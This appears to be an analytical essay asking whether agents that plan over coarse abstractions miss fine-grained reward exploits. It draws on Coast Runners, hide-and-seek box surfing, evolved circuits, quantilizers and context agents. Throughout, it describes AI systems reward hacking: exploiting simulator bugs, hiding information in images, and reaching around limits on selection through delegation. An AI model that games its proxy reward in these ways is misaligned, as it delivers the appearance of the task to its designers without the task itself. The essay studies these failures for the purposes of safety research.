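# Exploits below an agent's level of abstraction, and whether coarse planning prevents them

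## The question and the ideas it needs

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In a well-known case from a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list compiled by researchers and volunteers, attributes the trick to a quirk in Box2D, the physics engine behind the simulation. When one leg clipped into the other, the engine generated phantom forces that moved the body along.

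Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming*, a post on the blog of the AI laboratory DeepMind, that this matters for real machines as well as simulators, because "the underlying problem isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction". The designer's simplified picture, in which simulated legs behave like legs, left out what happens when two of them overlap. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to a system that manages traffic. Its designers may assume, probably without saying so, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find one. They expect more mistakes of this kind as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

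In both cases the faulty abstraction is the designer's. But agents rely on abstractions too, because no agent with limited computation can plan over every detail of its world. If the agent's own description also leaves out the overlapping legs, it would seem unable to plan the slide, for much the same reason that the designer failed to foresee it. The question is whether agents that plan over simplified descriptions miss the exploits that depend on fine detail, or exploit those details in some other way.

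The walking robot example cannot settle this question because the list places it under evolved creatures. A search produces these creatures by keeping whichever variants score well, and it needs no plan or model of the world to do so.

### Rewards and what they stand in for

Much of the relevant work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which agents learn from experience to collect as much numerical reward as they can. For example, a program might get a point for every target it hits in a video game and learn to hit more of them with practice. An agent's *policy* specifies an action, or a probability for each available action, given the state of the world. "If the ball is to the left of the bat, move left" is a policy for a simple bat-and-ball game. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, where each reward usually counts for a little less with each step of delay.

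The *true objective* is what the designer had in mind, and the *proxy reward* is the number that the software computes and training optimizes. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the true objective was to finish the race quickly. Krakovna and colleagues recount that the proxy reward gave points for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This behavior and the sliding robot's are both specification gaming. A boat that steered badly and finished late would not qualify, because *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, uses the term only for clear hacks, not for solutions that are just suboptimal.

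*Goodhart's law* is the more general tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. They also offer what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Informally, reward hacking happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance according to the true reward. A proxy is *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score.

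Their cleaning robot example shows that a small change in the true reward can make a harmless proxy harmful. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy ignores the differences between rooms, but this is harmless because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, that no longer holds. Cleaning the attic and bedroom still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone on the proxy (2 against 1), but it now scores lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3).

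Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant. So practically any proxy worth using is hackable in principle. But the definition of hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exist. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path the search for better policies takes, so their result doesn't show whether a particular kind of agent will ever find the bad policy.

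### Why nobody plans in full detail

To plan is to compare courses of action by working out their likely results from a model of the world. Charlie Steiner, in *hierarchical planning context agents*, considers what it would mean to do this completely for a trip to buy groceries. The plan would need a branch for every eventuality, down to which shelf the peanut butter is on. Every branch would also have to specify, moment by moment, how hard to work each muscle group. Nobody shops like this. A shopper decides to cycle to the supermarket, get some vegetables and tofu, and come home. The shoes and the coat come up when it is time to leave, and the muscles come up later still, well below anything the shopper thinks of as the plan. (Steiner's "context agents" are a formal version of this style of planning.)

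The obstacle is the number of possible action sequences. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell estimate that a human life involves 20 trillion motor commands, and guess that typing a single character takes about a hundred. Even with only two options for each command, one keystroke would have 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. Their own planner for a tidying robot had a milder form of this problem. It had to expand each high-level plan into motor commands before it could tell whether the plan was feasible and how efficient it was, and it became prohibitively slow when the robot had more than about five objects to put away. They point out that people commit to "take out the trash" without first working out the movements involved.

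Psychologists have reached similar conclusions about human planning. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) explains that people use heuristics and abstractions, and programmers build them into algorithms, because naive planning takes too much computation. These aids direct limited computation to the parts of a problem that matter most. According to *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022), people set themselves subgoals because subgoals reduce the work of planning individual actions. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) models people as first building a simplified picture, tailored to the task, and then planning inside it. It calls this "value-guided construal". Standard accounts had assumed that people hold a complete picture of the task and then search it with shortcuts.

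### Coarse states and long actions

An agent can simplify its planning by describing states of the world more coarsely, choosing among longer stretches of behaviour, or both.

A *state abstraction* is a mapping that treats many detailed states of the world as one coarse state. For example, a robot uses one if it records only that it is "in the storage room", whatever its exact coordinates and heading. David Abel writes this as a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ from true states to abstract states in his dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The aim is to group similar states without changing anything important about the problem. What counts as important depends on the person or system that chooses the groups.

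The coarse state also needs a reward, usually a weighted average of the rewards of the detailed states inside it. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how often the agent visits each detailed state as a natural choice of weights. With these weights, a corner of the storage room that the robot rarely enters has little effect on the reward it expects from the room. A policy defined over the coarse states prescribes the same behaviour in all the detailed states that share a coarse state, so it cannot contain an instruction for that corner alone.

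A *macro-action* is a behaviour lasting many time steps that a planner treats as one choice, such as "go to the storage room". The reinforcement learning term is *option*. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes an option as having three components: a specification of the states in which it may start, a policy that picks the detailed actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Planning with options can reduce hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of decisions.

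A *coarse planner* is an agent, or part of one, that compares plans only in terms of coarse states and macro-actions. A *low-level controller* is the part that turns a macro-action into detailed actions. The delivery robot in the section *Hierarchical Control* of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence has something close to both. Its top layer holds a list of named places to visit. This layer looks up the coordinates of the next place, passes them down with a limit of 200 steps, and receives only one piece of information back, whether the robot has arrived. The layer below steers towards the coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker-like sensor touches an obstacle. The top layer does not represent the obstacle, the sensor or the turn. In the textbook, the list of places comes from outside. If a planner chose the list by comparing the rewards it expected from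 different places, the top of the robot would be a coarse planner in the full sense, with the steering layer as its low-level controller.

This kind of separation has a known drawback. Wolfe and colleagues describe a one-armed robot that has to put a cookbook on a shelf and take a remote control off it. A task planner that ignores geometry might schedule the book first, and the book would then block the remote. Planners that settle the high-level plan before looking at the details also miss more efficient ways to do things. According to the optimistic argument, this drawback could be a benefit, since the planner would also miss exploits in the details.

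### The optimistic argument in five premises

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct for their false assumptions instead of gaming them. They also observe that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. The same could be said of any weak agent, and nobody wants to make agents safe by making them incompetent. The argument about coarse planning is more interesting because the agent it describes may be very good at choosing where to go and in what order, and unable only to represent what happens when two simulated legs overlap.

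1. Agents with limited computation plan over coarse abstractions. This would be false if an agent could afford to search through detailed actions directly, or if it acted well without any coarse planning at all.

2. Many exploits lie in details that those abstractions merge, which is to say that they depend on differences between states or action sequences that the planner treats as the same. This would be false if most exploits resembled the boat's circling, which anyone could draw on a map of the course.

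3. The process that fills in the details does not select for proxy reward. This would be false if training adjusted the low-level controller to raise the proxy score, or if an engineer tried several controllers and kept the one that scored best.

4. Nothing shaped the abstraction itself to capture exploits. This would be false if the agent had learned its coarse states and macro-actions by finding out which distinctions earn reward, since a profitable bug is such a distinction.

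5. The agent does not refine its abstraction when that would pay. This would be false if the agent could notice a surprisingly high score, look more closely at what produced it, and add the missing detail to its plans.

Therefore coarse planners will seldom find exploits of the kind in premise 2. They may still find some, because a controller can always trigger a bug by accident while pursuing something else. Coarse planning does not protect against exploits like the boat's, which a coarse planner can represent. The conclusion needs premises 3, 4 and 5 together, because each rules out a different way for optimization of the proxy reward to act on details missing from the original plan.

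## What makes an exploit lie below an abstraction

Premise 2 is that many exploits lie in details that coarse abstractions merge. Checking this against real cases requires defining when an exploit lies below an abstraction, because one description of the world can leave out a detail that another includes.

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel describes an agent that has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's location consists of its position across the hallway and its position along it. The position across doesn't affect the best route, so Abel drops it. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 20 long, this reduces 100 detailed states to 20 coarse ones. Suppose we add to this example a software fault that gives the agent a point for every step it spends against the left wall in the tenth row. The five squares of that row still form one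 coarse state, although only one of them gives the point.

More generally, let $h$ be a detailed history: everything that the agent does and everything that happens around it, step by step. Let $\Phi(h)$ be the planner's coarse description of that history, which lists the coarse states along the way and the macro-actions that the planner chose. Let $G(h)$ be the total proxy reward. An exploit lies below the abstraction if there is a history $h$ that uses the exploit and a history $h'$ that does not, such that

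$$\Phi(h) = \Phi(h') \quad \text{but} \quad G(h) > G(h'),$$

and the exploit causes the difference in reward.

The condition about the cause is needed because any useful abstraction merges histories with slightly different rewards. A robot that crosses the same room ten times will be slightly faster on some trips than others, and without the condition, every fast trip would count as an exploit.

The definition is also relative to a description, so calling a bug "low-level" is incomplete without saying which description it lies below. A planner that kept both coordinates, for example, could write "stand by the left wall in row ten" into its plan, so the fault would not lie below that planner's description.

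### State, action and timing

The hallway fault lies below the abstraction because the state leaves out a detail, but that omission alone does not stop the agent from exploiting the fault. In Abel's construction, the simplified problem has fewer states but keeps all the original actions. The agent cannot tell the left side of row ten from the right, but it can still follow the rule "in row ten, step left" and reach the wall after at most four steps. It would then collect the points without representing the wall.

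Macro-actions remove that option. If the planner can only choose "advance to the next row", then walking along the left wall and walking down the middle are the same plan, and the low-level controller determines which one happens. The fault now lies below the abstraction in the planner's actions as well as in its state.

An exploit can also lie below an abstraction because it depends on timing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers, describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft with the same mouse and keyboard controls that people use. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid has filled, the item appears in the inventory without being made. This phantom item is useless, so an agent with a phantom crafting table cannot go on to make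 a wooden pickaxe. But the reward function counted the item as obtained, although the agent had spent no materials on it. The exploit depends entirely on when the inventory closes, so a planner with the single choice "make a crafting table" would treat closing it early and closing it normally as the same action.

### The designer's abstraction and the agent's

Krakovna and colleagues saw a failure of abstraction in the sliding robot, but the abstraction that failed was the designer's. The optimistic argument depends on exploits lying below the agent's abstraction. An agent that chooses its movements one by one can easily find a bug that the designer never imagined.

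In the best-documented example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders earned a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps, but the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them in place before building their shelters.

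Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get on top of the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent grips the box beneath it while pushing itself forwards, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, so a designer who pictures the agents as people will not think of it.

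Baker and colleagues' agents had no such picture. At every time step, each agent set a force along two horizontal axes and a turning force, and chose whether to grab or lock an object. Its inputs included the positions and velocities of the objects in view. Pushing while on top of a box was the same kind of choice as pushing on the floor. The agents also had no coarse planner. A neural network turned observations directly into actions, and training made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected. So box surfing lay below the designer's abstraction but not below the agent's, because the agent did not group the relevant actions into coarser ones.

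An agent's inputs matter in the same way as its actions. For example, an agent playing Pokémon collected novelty rewards from flickering flowers because it observed the screen's pixels.

A list of physics bugs therefore cannot establish premise 2 by itself. Each bug shows that a designer overlooked something, but not that a coarse planner would have overlooked it too. Judging that requires imagining a planner that was not there when the exploit happened.

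### Which exploits a coarse plan could contain

Planners differ, so classifying exploits requires a reference planner. Suppose it tracks places and objects and chooses among ordinary behaviours such as moving, pushing, attacking or crafting. An exploit is visible to this planner if it consists of choosing certain behaviours in certain places and in a certain order, and lies below the planner's abstraction if it consists of carrying out a behaviour in a particular way.

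By this standard the Coast Runners exploit is visible. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat circled in an isolated lagoon with three targets. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. A coarse plan can include "go to the lagoon and keep circling". The boat also timed its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared, which a planner that treats every lap as the same macro-action could not specify. Bad timing would presumably have lowered its score, but the boat failed at the race because it stayed in the lagoon, and that decision is part of the coarse plan.

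Dharna and colleagues add that the boat probably would not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A coarse planner would have both the target locations and the lagoon on its map.

Two cases from the strategy game StarCraft II are also visible. Both come from a research benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. One version rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units' shields recover over time, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units when they could. This exploit requires some waiting but not precise control.

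The other case involved a flaw in the software around the game. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that in early experiments the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. The team then looked at what the agents were doing and found that the units had run outside the simulator's "field of control", the area where the learning agents controlled them. Outside that area, the simulator handed the units over to StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent and fought for them. The benchmark's designers then changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

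This exploit is as obscure to a designer as any physics bug, because it depends on how one piece of software passes control to another, but a planner can express it as one move on a map if the map has a separate place for the area beyond the boundary. If the planner has such a place but has never sent units there, it lacks a fact that a single visit could supply. If its map merges the two sides of the boundary, it cannot distinguish the plan that wins from the plan that doesn't, however often it visits. The exploit lies below the abstraction only in the second case. Ignorance and coarseness are easy to confuse here because either would keep the planner from leaving the area on purpose.

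Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes differently, separating exploits of a badly chosen objective, such as the boat's, from exploits of weaknesses in the environment. They put both the field of control and box surfing in the second group. This division shows which of the designer's assumptions failed, but it doesn't reliably show how far below an abstraction an exploit lies, because some weaknesses in an environment are large enough for any planner to detect.

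The exploits in hide-and-seek lie at different levels of abstraction. In an early version the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. A coarse planner could easily come up with this. In the bounded arena, hiders learned to stop the seekers from using a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which made it pass through the arena wall. A planner that chooses "push the ramp into the corner" doesn't distinguish between pushes at the right and wrong angles, so this exploit lies below its abstraction of actions.

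Box surfing falls in between. Most of it is a route in which the agent takes the box to the ramp, climbs up, and travels to the shelter. A planner could represent this route if its coarse states recorded that the agent was standing on a box and it had a macro-action for travelling on one. If the states recorded only the agent's location, the planner could not distinguish travelling on foot from travelling by box until the agent came over the shelter wall.

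The simulated humanoid that learned to move on its hips is also a borderline case. Walking tasks like this one normally end when the robot's torso drops below a set height, because a fallen robot is unlikely to learn anything useful. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff and ran an algorithm that searches for many different gaits, distinguished by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. They assumed that this fraction could not be zero for both feet. The humanoid immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

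Dharna and colleagues count this among exploits of bugs in a physics engine, but the slide they describe doesn't seem to need a bug, since the designers had removed the rule that would have stopped it. A planner that only chooses where the robot should go has the same macro-action for walking to the door and sliding to it, so the exploit lies below its abstraction. A planner that could also choose between standing and lying down might include the slide in its plan. It is debatable whether this was specification gaming, because the algorithm was meant to find unusual gaits and it found one.

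### Circuits that used the physics beneath their design

Some of the clearest cases of exploits below an abstraction come from hardware. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design electronic circuits on a real board. The algorithm set a grid of switches connecting transistors, measured how well each resulting circuit worked, and kept and varied the better ones. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, running at 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency, to see what the algorithm would use instead.

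The score rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and holding it steady. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency of its signal fluctuated rapidly. Dharna and colleagues explain that the circuit was working as a radio receiver. The metal tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These waves were stable enough over each 2-millisecond measurement to look like a steady oscillation.

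An engineer would describe this circuit by listing its components and switch settings. But the same circuit with the same settings would presumably have scored much worse in a room without computers, because it would have had nothing to amplify. The exploit therefore lies below the engineer's description of the state, because even a careful list of the connections leaves out the radio waves in the room.

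Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had evolved an even stranger circuit in 1996, using a reconfigurable digital chip to tell two tones apart. Digital design relies on an abstraction in which every wire carries either a 0 or a 1, although the actual voltage varies continuously, and a clock signal determines when these values count. The abstraction leaves out the in-between voltages and the moments between clock ticks. Thompson's circuit had no clock. Five of its 37 logic gates had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet it stopped working when they lost power. The circuit apparently used some electromagnetic effect between parts of the chip, which lies below the digital abstraction in both state and timing.

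Such circuits are hard to explain even after the fact. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complained that test equipment could reach only a small region of a commercial reconfigurable chip, so he designed his own board as an alternative. The board did not fully solve the problem. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining many of their circuits, including those that generated a wave as intended.

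Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, so it was not specification gaming, but it shows how far below a designer's description a solution can lie. Both circuits support the claim that useful details exist below good abstractions. They are not evidence that a coarse planner would miss those details, because the searches that produced the circuits, like the search behind the sliding robot, did no planning.

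### Weird machines

These cases are unlikely to be flukes, because even careful engineers find it difficult to build a system with no behaviour beyond its specification. Security researchers, among them Sergey Bratus and Thomas Dullien, have a general explanation for this difficulty based on the *weird machine*, their term for the unintended computer that exists inside an ordinary one.

The specification for a vending machine's software might have three states: waiting for a coin, waiting for a selection and dispensing a drink. But the software runs on a physical computer, whose state includes the contents of its memory. Even 100 bits of memory can hold 2<sup>100</sup> different patterns. Some of these patterns correspond to the three specified states, but most do not, so the designer never decided what the machine should do when they occur.

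If a programming mistake or an unexpected input puts the computer into one of these states, the program may keep running. Its instructions then operate on whatever is in memory, and the results follow rules that nobody wrote. The computer has in effect become a different machine, and a person who controls its later inputs may be able to operate it for their own purposes. Even a small flaw can make a very large range of behaviour possible.

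This adds to the formal test, because the hallway abstraction merges states that Abel knew about, whereas the vending machine's specification omits most of the computer's states. The result is much the same for a planner, because its state abstraction has to classify even states the designer didn't anticipate, and can merge them with familiar ones. For example, it might classify a ramp that has passed through the arena wall as "ramp in the corner", along with ramps that are really there.

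The same thing can happen when the environment is a neural network that imitates a game. For example, a controller trained inside a learned model of Doom moved in ways that kept fireballs from forming.

Weird machines therefore make it very likely that a complicated system has behaviour below any manageable description of it. We can't infer from this how much of that behaviour earns reward. Most of the vending machine's unintended states would presumably produce a crash or a meaningless display rather than a free drink. Premise 2 depends on how many of the exploits that agents actually find lie below a coarse planner's abstraction, and only cases can help us estimate that.

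### How far the cases support premise 2

The sliding robot with the hooked legs brings the number of cases to eleven. The reference planner could represent four of them: the lagoon, the recovering shields, the field of control and the hiders who ran away with a wall. Five lie below its abstraction: the hooked legs, the phantom Minecraft items, the ramp in the corner and the two evolved circuits. Whether it could represent the other two, box surfing and the gliding humanoid, depends on which positions and postures it tracks.

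Five of the eleven cases support premise 2, or seven on a generous reading. This support is somewhat weaker than it looks, because three of the five came from evolutionary searches, and one of those three, Thompson's circuit, was not specification gaming. The ramp and the phantom items are the only clear examples from reinforcement learning. The cases still support the premise, which claims only that many exploits lie below the agent's level of abstraction, but they count against the claim that most do.

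These examples don't show how often such exploits happen. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, and contacted researchers who they thought had a suitable story. Ten of their 26 anecdotes come from the public record, and the other 16 are new. This is a sensible way to collect instructive examples, but it leaves out unsurprising ones. When an agent exploits an obvious loophole early in a project, its designers are likely to fix the reward without thinking the story worth submitting. Selecting for surprise probably favours exploits that lie below the designer's abstraction, and many of those will also lie below a coarse planner's.

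The anecdotes are also biased in the other direction, because researchers can report only the exploits they notice, and exploits in fine detail are the easiest to miss. Anyone who watches the video can see a boat going in circles, but CycleGAN, an image-translation system, encoded information about aerial photographs in maps that looked normal to the naked eye. Five out of eleven could therefore be too high or too low, and the anecdotes don't show which.

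## Why a coarse planner might overlook fine-grained exploits

If an exploit lies below a planner's level of abstraction, the planner can't include it in a plan. But it might still choose a coarse plan that happens to lead to the exploit, if that plan scores well enough. Anyone who argues that coarse planning prevents these exploits therefore has to explain why an exploit would barely affect the scores of coarse plans.

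### How averaging hides a rare exploit

The explanation lies in the weighted average that gives a coarse state its reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* assigns a weight $w(s)$ to every detailed state $s$, and the weights within each coarse state $s_\phi$ add up to 1. If the reward $R$ depends only on the current state and action, the coarse reward for an action $a$ is

$$R_\phi(s_\phi, a) = \sum_{s \in s_\phi} w(s)\, R(s, a).$$

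The coarse model's predictions about which state comes next are weighted averages too.

In the hallway with the software fault, the agent gets a point for every step it spends against the left wall in row ten. If all five squares in the row have equal weight, a step in row ten is worth 0.2 points in the model. If the weights instead describe an agent that keeps to the middle and is against the wall for one step in a thousand, the value falls to 0.001. Neither figure is right for any square in the row, because the wall square gives one point and the other four give none. Abel accepts this kind of error, and describes the hallway model as wrong but potentially useful. According to the optimistic argument, the error makes the model safe, because the averaged value doesn't show that a step against the wall earns a full point.

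The fault still shows after averaging if the agent can choose its steps one by one, because the model keeps a separate average for each action. Suppose a step earns the point if it ends against the wall. Of the five squares in row ten, stepping left does this from the wall square, where the agent bumps into the wall and stays put, and from the square beside it. If the squares are weighted equally, the model predicts 0.4 points for stepping left in row ten and none for stepping right. This could be enough for a planner to choose "step left", which leads it to the wall.

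The optimistic argument is therefore strongest when the exploit is rare and the planner doesn't choose the detailed actions that trigger it.

### A delivery robot with eight routes

In this invented example, a simulated robot has to deliver a parcel, and its planner chooses one of eight routes. The proxy reward is a score for the whole trip. Without exploits, the best route scores 10 and the others score less. Route B normally scores 8, but one in a million ways of driving it triggers a simulator bug that raises the trip's score to 100.

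The planner chooses only the route. A low-level controller chooses the wheel movements, and in this first version of the example it picks at random from a million equally likely ways of driving each route. The expected score of route B is then

$$0.999999 \times 8 + 0.000001 \times 100 = 8.000092.$$

The planner takes the intended route and scores 10. An optimizer that compared all eight million ways of driving would score 100 by finding the one that triggers the bug.

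The planner can't exploit the bug because it has no way to specify the controller's wheel movements. The intended route would therefore still be the better choice even if its designer told it that the bug exists, how often it occurs and how much reward it gives.

Abel uses the term *value loss* for the gap between the best possible policy and the best one that an abstraction can express. He devotes much of his dissertation to keeping this loss small because "if a good policy cannot even be represented, it certainly cannot be learned". A bad policy that happens to score well also cannot be learned if it cannot be represented. The robot's planner has a value loss of 90 points, all of which it would have gained by exploiting the bug.

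Each time the bug occurs, it adds 92 points to route B's usual score. Route B needs 2 more points on average to match the honest route, so the planner prefers route B only if the bug occurs on more than about one trip in 46.

| How often route B triggers the bug | Expected score of route B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 8.000092 | Honest route |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 8.092 | Honest route |
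| 1 trip in 100 | 8.92 | Honest route |
| 1 trip in 40 | 10.3 | Route B |
| 1 trip in 10 | 17.2 | Route B |

The size of the reward also matters. A one-in-a-million bug would give route B the higher average score if it was worth more than 2,000,008 points, which is conceivable if the simulator's arithmetic breaks down. The planner would then send the robot along route B every time, even though it would score 8 on almost every trip.

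A planner that estimates these averages from experience will usually reach the same decision. After 1,000 trips along route B, the chance that it has seen the bug at least once is about one in a thousand. If it has seen the bug once, its estimate for route B is 8.092, still well below 10. A single lucky trip can mislead it only if that trip is among the first 45, and the estimate falls again as the planner makes more ordinary trips.

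Over long training, though, even a rare event can happen many times. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents played about 380 million games. In that many trips along route B, the robot would trigger the bug about 380 times. The planner's average would still hardly change, but any other part of the agent that learned from individual trips would have about 380 examples of the bug.

### Counting selection in bits

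Selection can be measured in *bits*, where each bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Choosing one route from eight takes 3 bits, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. Choosing one way of driving from a million takes about 20 more, because $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$. The optimizer that found the bug among eight million possibilities performed about 23 bits of selection, compared with 3 for the coarse planner.

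This limits how often the planner could trigger the bug, even if it tried. A robot that picked its route at random would trigger the bug on one trip in eight million. The best the planner could do is always choose route B, which would raise this to one in a million. In general, $k$ bits of selection can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $2^k$.

The limit holds however intelligent the planner is. A planner that always chose the best of the eight routes would still be making only a 3-bit choice.

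But the bits add up when a planner makes many choices. Suppose the designer divides each trip into seven stretches and lets the planner choose among eight ways of driving each one. Its choices then total 21 bits, enough in principle to single out one way of driving in a million. It can find the bug only if its options separate the movements that trigger the bug from those that don't. Shorter macro-actions make that separation more likely.

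Bits also don't measure how hard an exploit is to find. If only the exact movements earn anything extra, a search may need about a million attempts along route B. But if near misses also earn slightly more than ordinary trips, the search can follow those improvements and find the exploit much sooner. Both searches select one possibility from a million, so both count as about 20 bits.

### Quantilizers limit selection on purpose

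The robot's planner performs little selection because it has few options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed deliberately limiting selection in an agent that can compare many more options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each available action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, a number measuring how good their results are likely to be, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10 percent when $q = 0.1$).

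Taylor was concerned about harms that the utility function leaves out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked action could choose one that people would almost never take, however much damage it did. A quantilizer can make any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c$ is a cost that is never negative, it follows that

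$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Choosing from the top 10 percent therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent causes at most a hundred times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is.

A quantilizer with $q = 1/8$ performs at most 3 bits of selection, the same as a planner with eight routes. Suppose its base distribution gives equal weight to all eight million ways of driving, and every way of driving the honest route scores 10. Its top eighth contains the one way of driving that triggers the bug and 999,999 ways of driving the honest route. The quantilizer picks from these at random, so on average it triggers the bug on one trip in a million, and it scores 10 on the rest. With $q = 1/8{,}000{,}000$, it would trigger the bug every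 time. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the choice of $q$ as a trade-off between effectiveness and risk, which designers can set according to how much risk they will accept.

The quantilizer gives the bug the highest score but usually picks something else because it picks at random, whereas the coarse planner never compares the bug with anything.

Both depend on something they do not control. For the quantilizer, this is the base distribution, and its guarantee is only as good as that distribution. *When to use quantilization* offers a reason to trust distributions based on a teacher's behaviour. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures in the reward function, but should remember to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. Unpenalized failures should therefore be rare in the teacher's behaviour.

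The controller's way of driving serves as the coarse planner's base distribution, but there may be no such reason to trust it. If the controller triggered the bug on half of its trips along route B, the route's expected score would be 54, and the planner would choose that route without needing any more bits than before.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly, and the bound above suggests why. An agent that picks from the top 10 percent at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it would be without that selection. The robot that plans seven short stretches has the same problem.

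Delegation can also defeat coarse planning. An agent that only needs to do well enough might build a second agent that maximizes, since this is a very effective way to do well enough. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution assigns very low probability to delegating to a maximizer. A coarse planner has no such protection if delegation is one of its options. If one of the robot's eight choices were "practise route B until the score stops improving", 3 bits would be enough to start a search that supplied the remaining bits needed to specify the exploit.

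### Charlie Steiner's context agents

Steiner's "context agents" apply coarse planning to a whole agent, including the parts that fill in the details. A *context* is a small model of part of the world, with its own states and actions. The agent starts in one context with a reward function, works out the best policy, and takes that policy's first action. If that action is basic, such as a muscle movement, the agent performs it, observes the result and starts again from the first context. Otherwise, the action opens another context and sets the agent's goal there. On the grocery trip, for example, "go to the store" is an action in one context and the goal in the next.

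The contexts don't have to form a strict hierarchy. If a cyclist's light fails on the way to the store, the plan for cycling may then include buying batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" for a different purpose.

Steiner expects this way of planning to make Goodhart's law less of a problem. He imagines an agent with the goal "do good things". If it searched all possible plans, it might find the easiest outcome to achieve that technically counted as good, and then kill anyone who might stop it. In a context agent, the same goal could open a context for choosing among charitable causes, which could open another for curing malaria. The agent never considers the murderous plan because no context includes it as an option. Similarly, an agent told to "get some groceries" goes to a shop, although robbing a neighbour would also produce groceries, because it has learned what people mean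 by the phrase.

This protection depends more on which options a context contains than on how many. A list of eight plans could include robbing the neighbour. Steiner's contexts leave it out because they encode a lot of information about how people behave, and he recognizes that this conflicts with his hope that agents could learn contexts without human guidance. His agent therefore resembles a quantilizer with a trustworthy base distribution, a comparison he partly makes himself. The delivery robot's planner, by contrast, avoids the bug without having learned anything about what people want.

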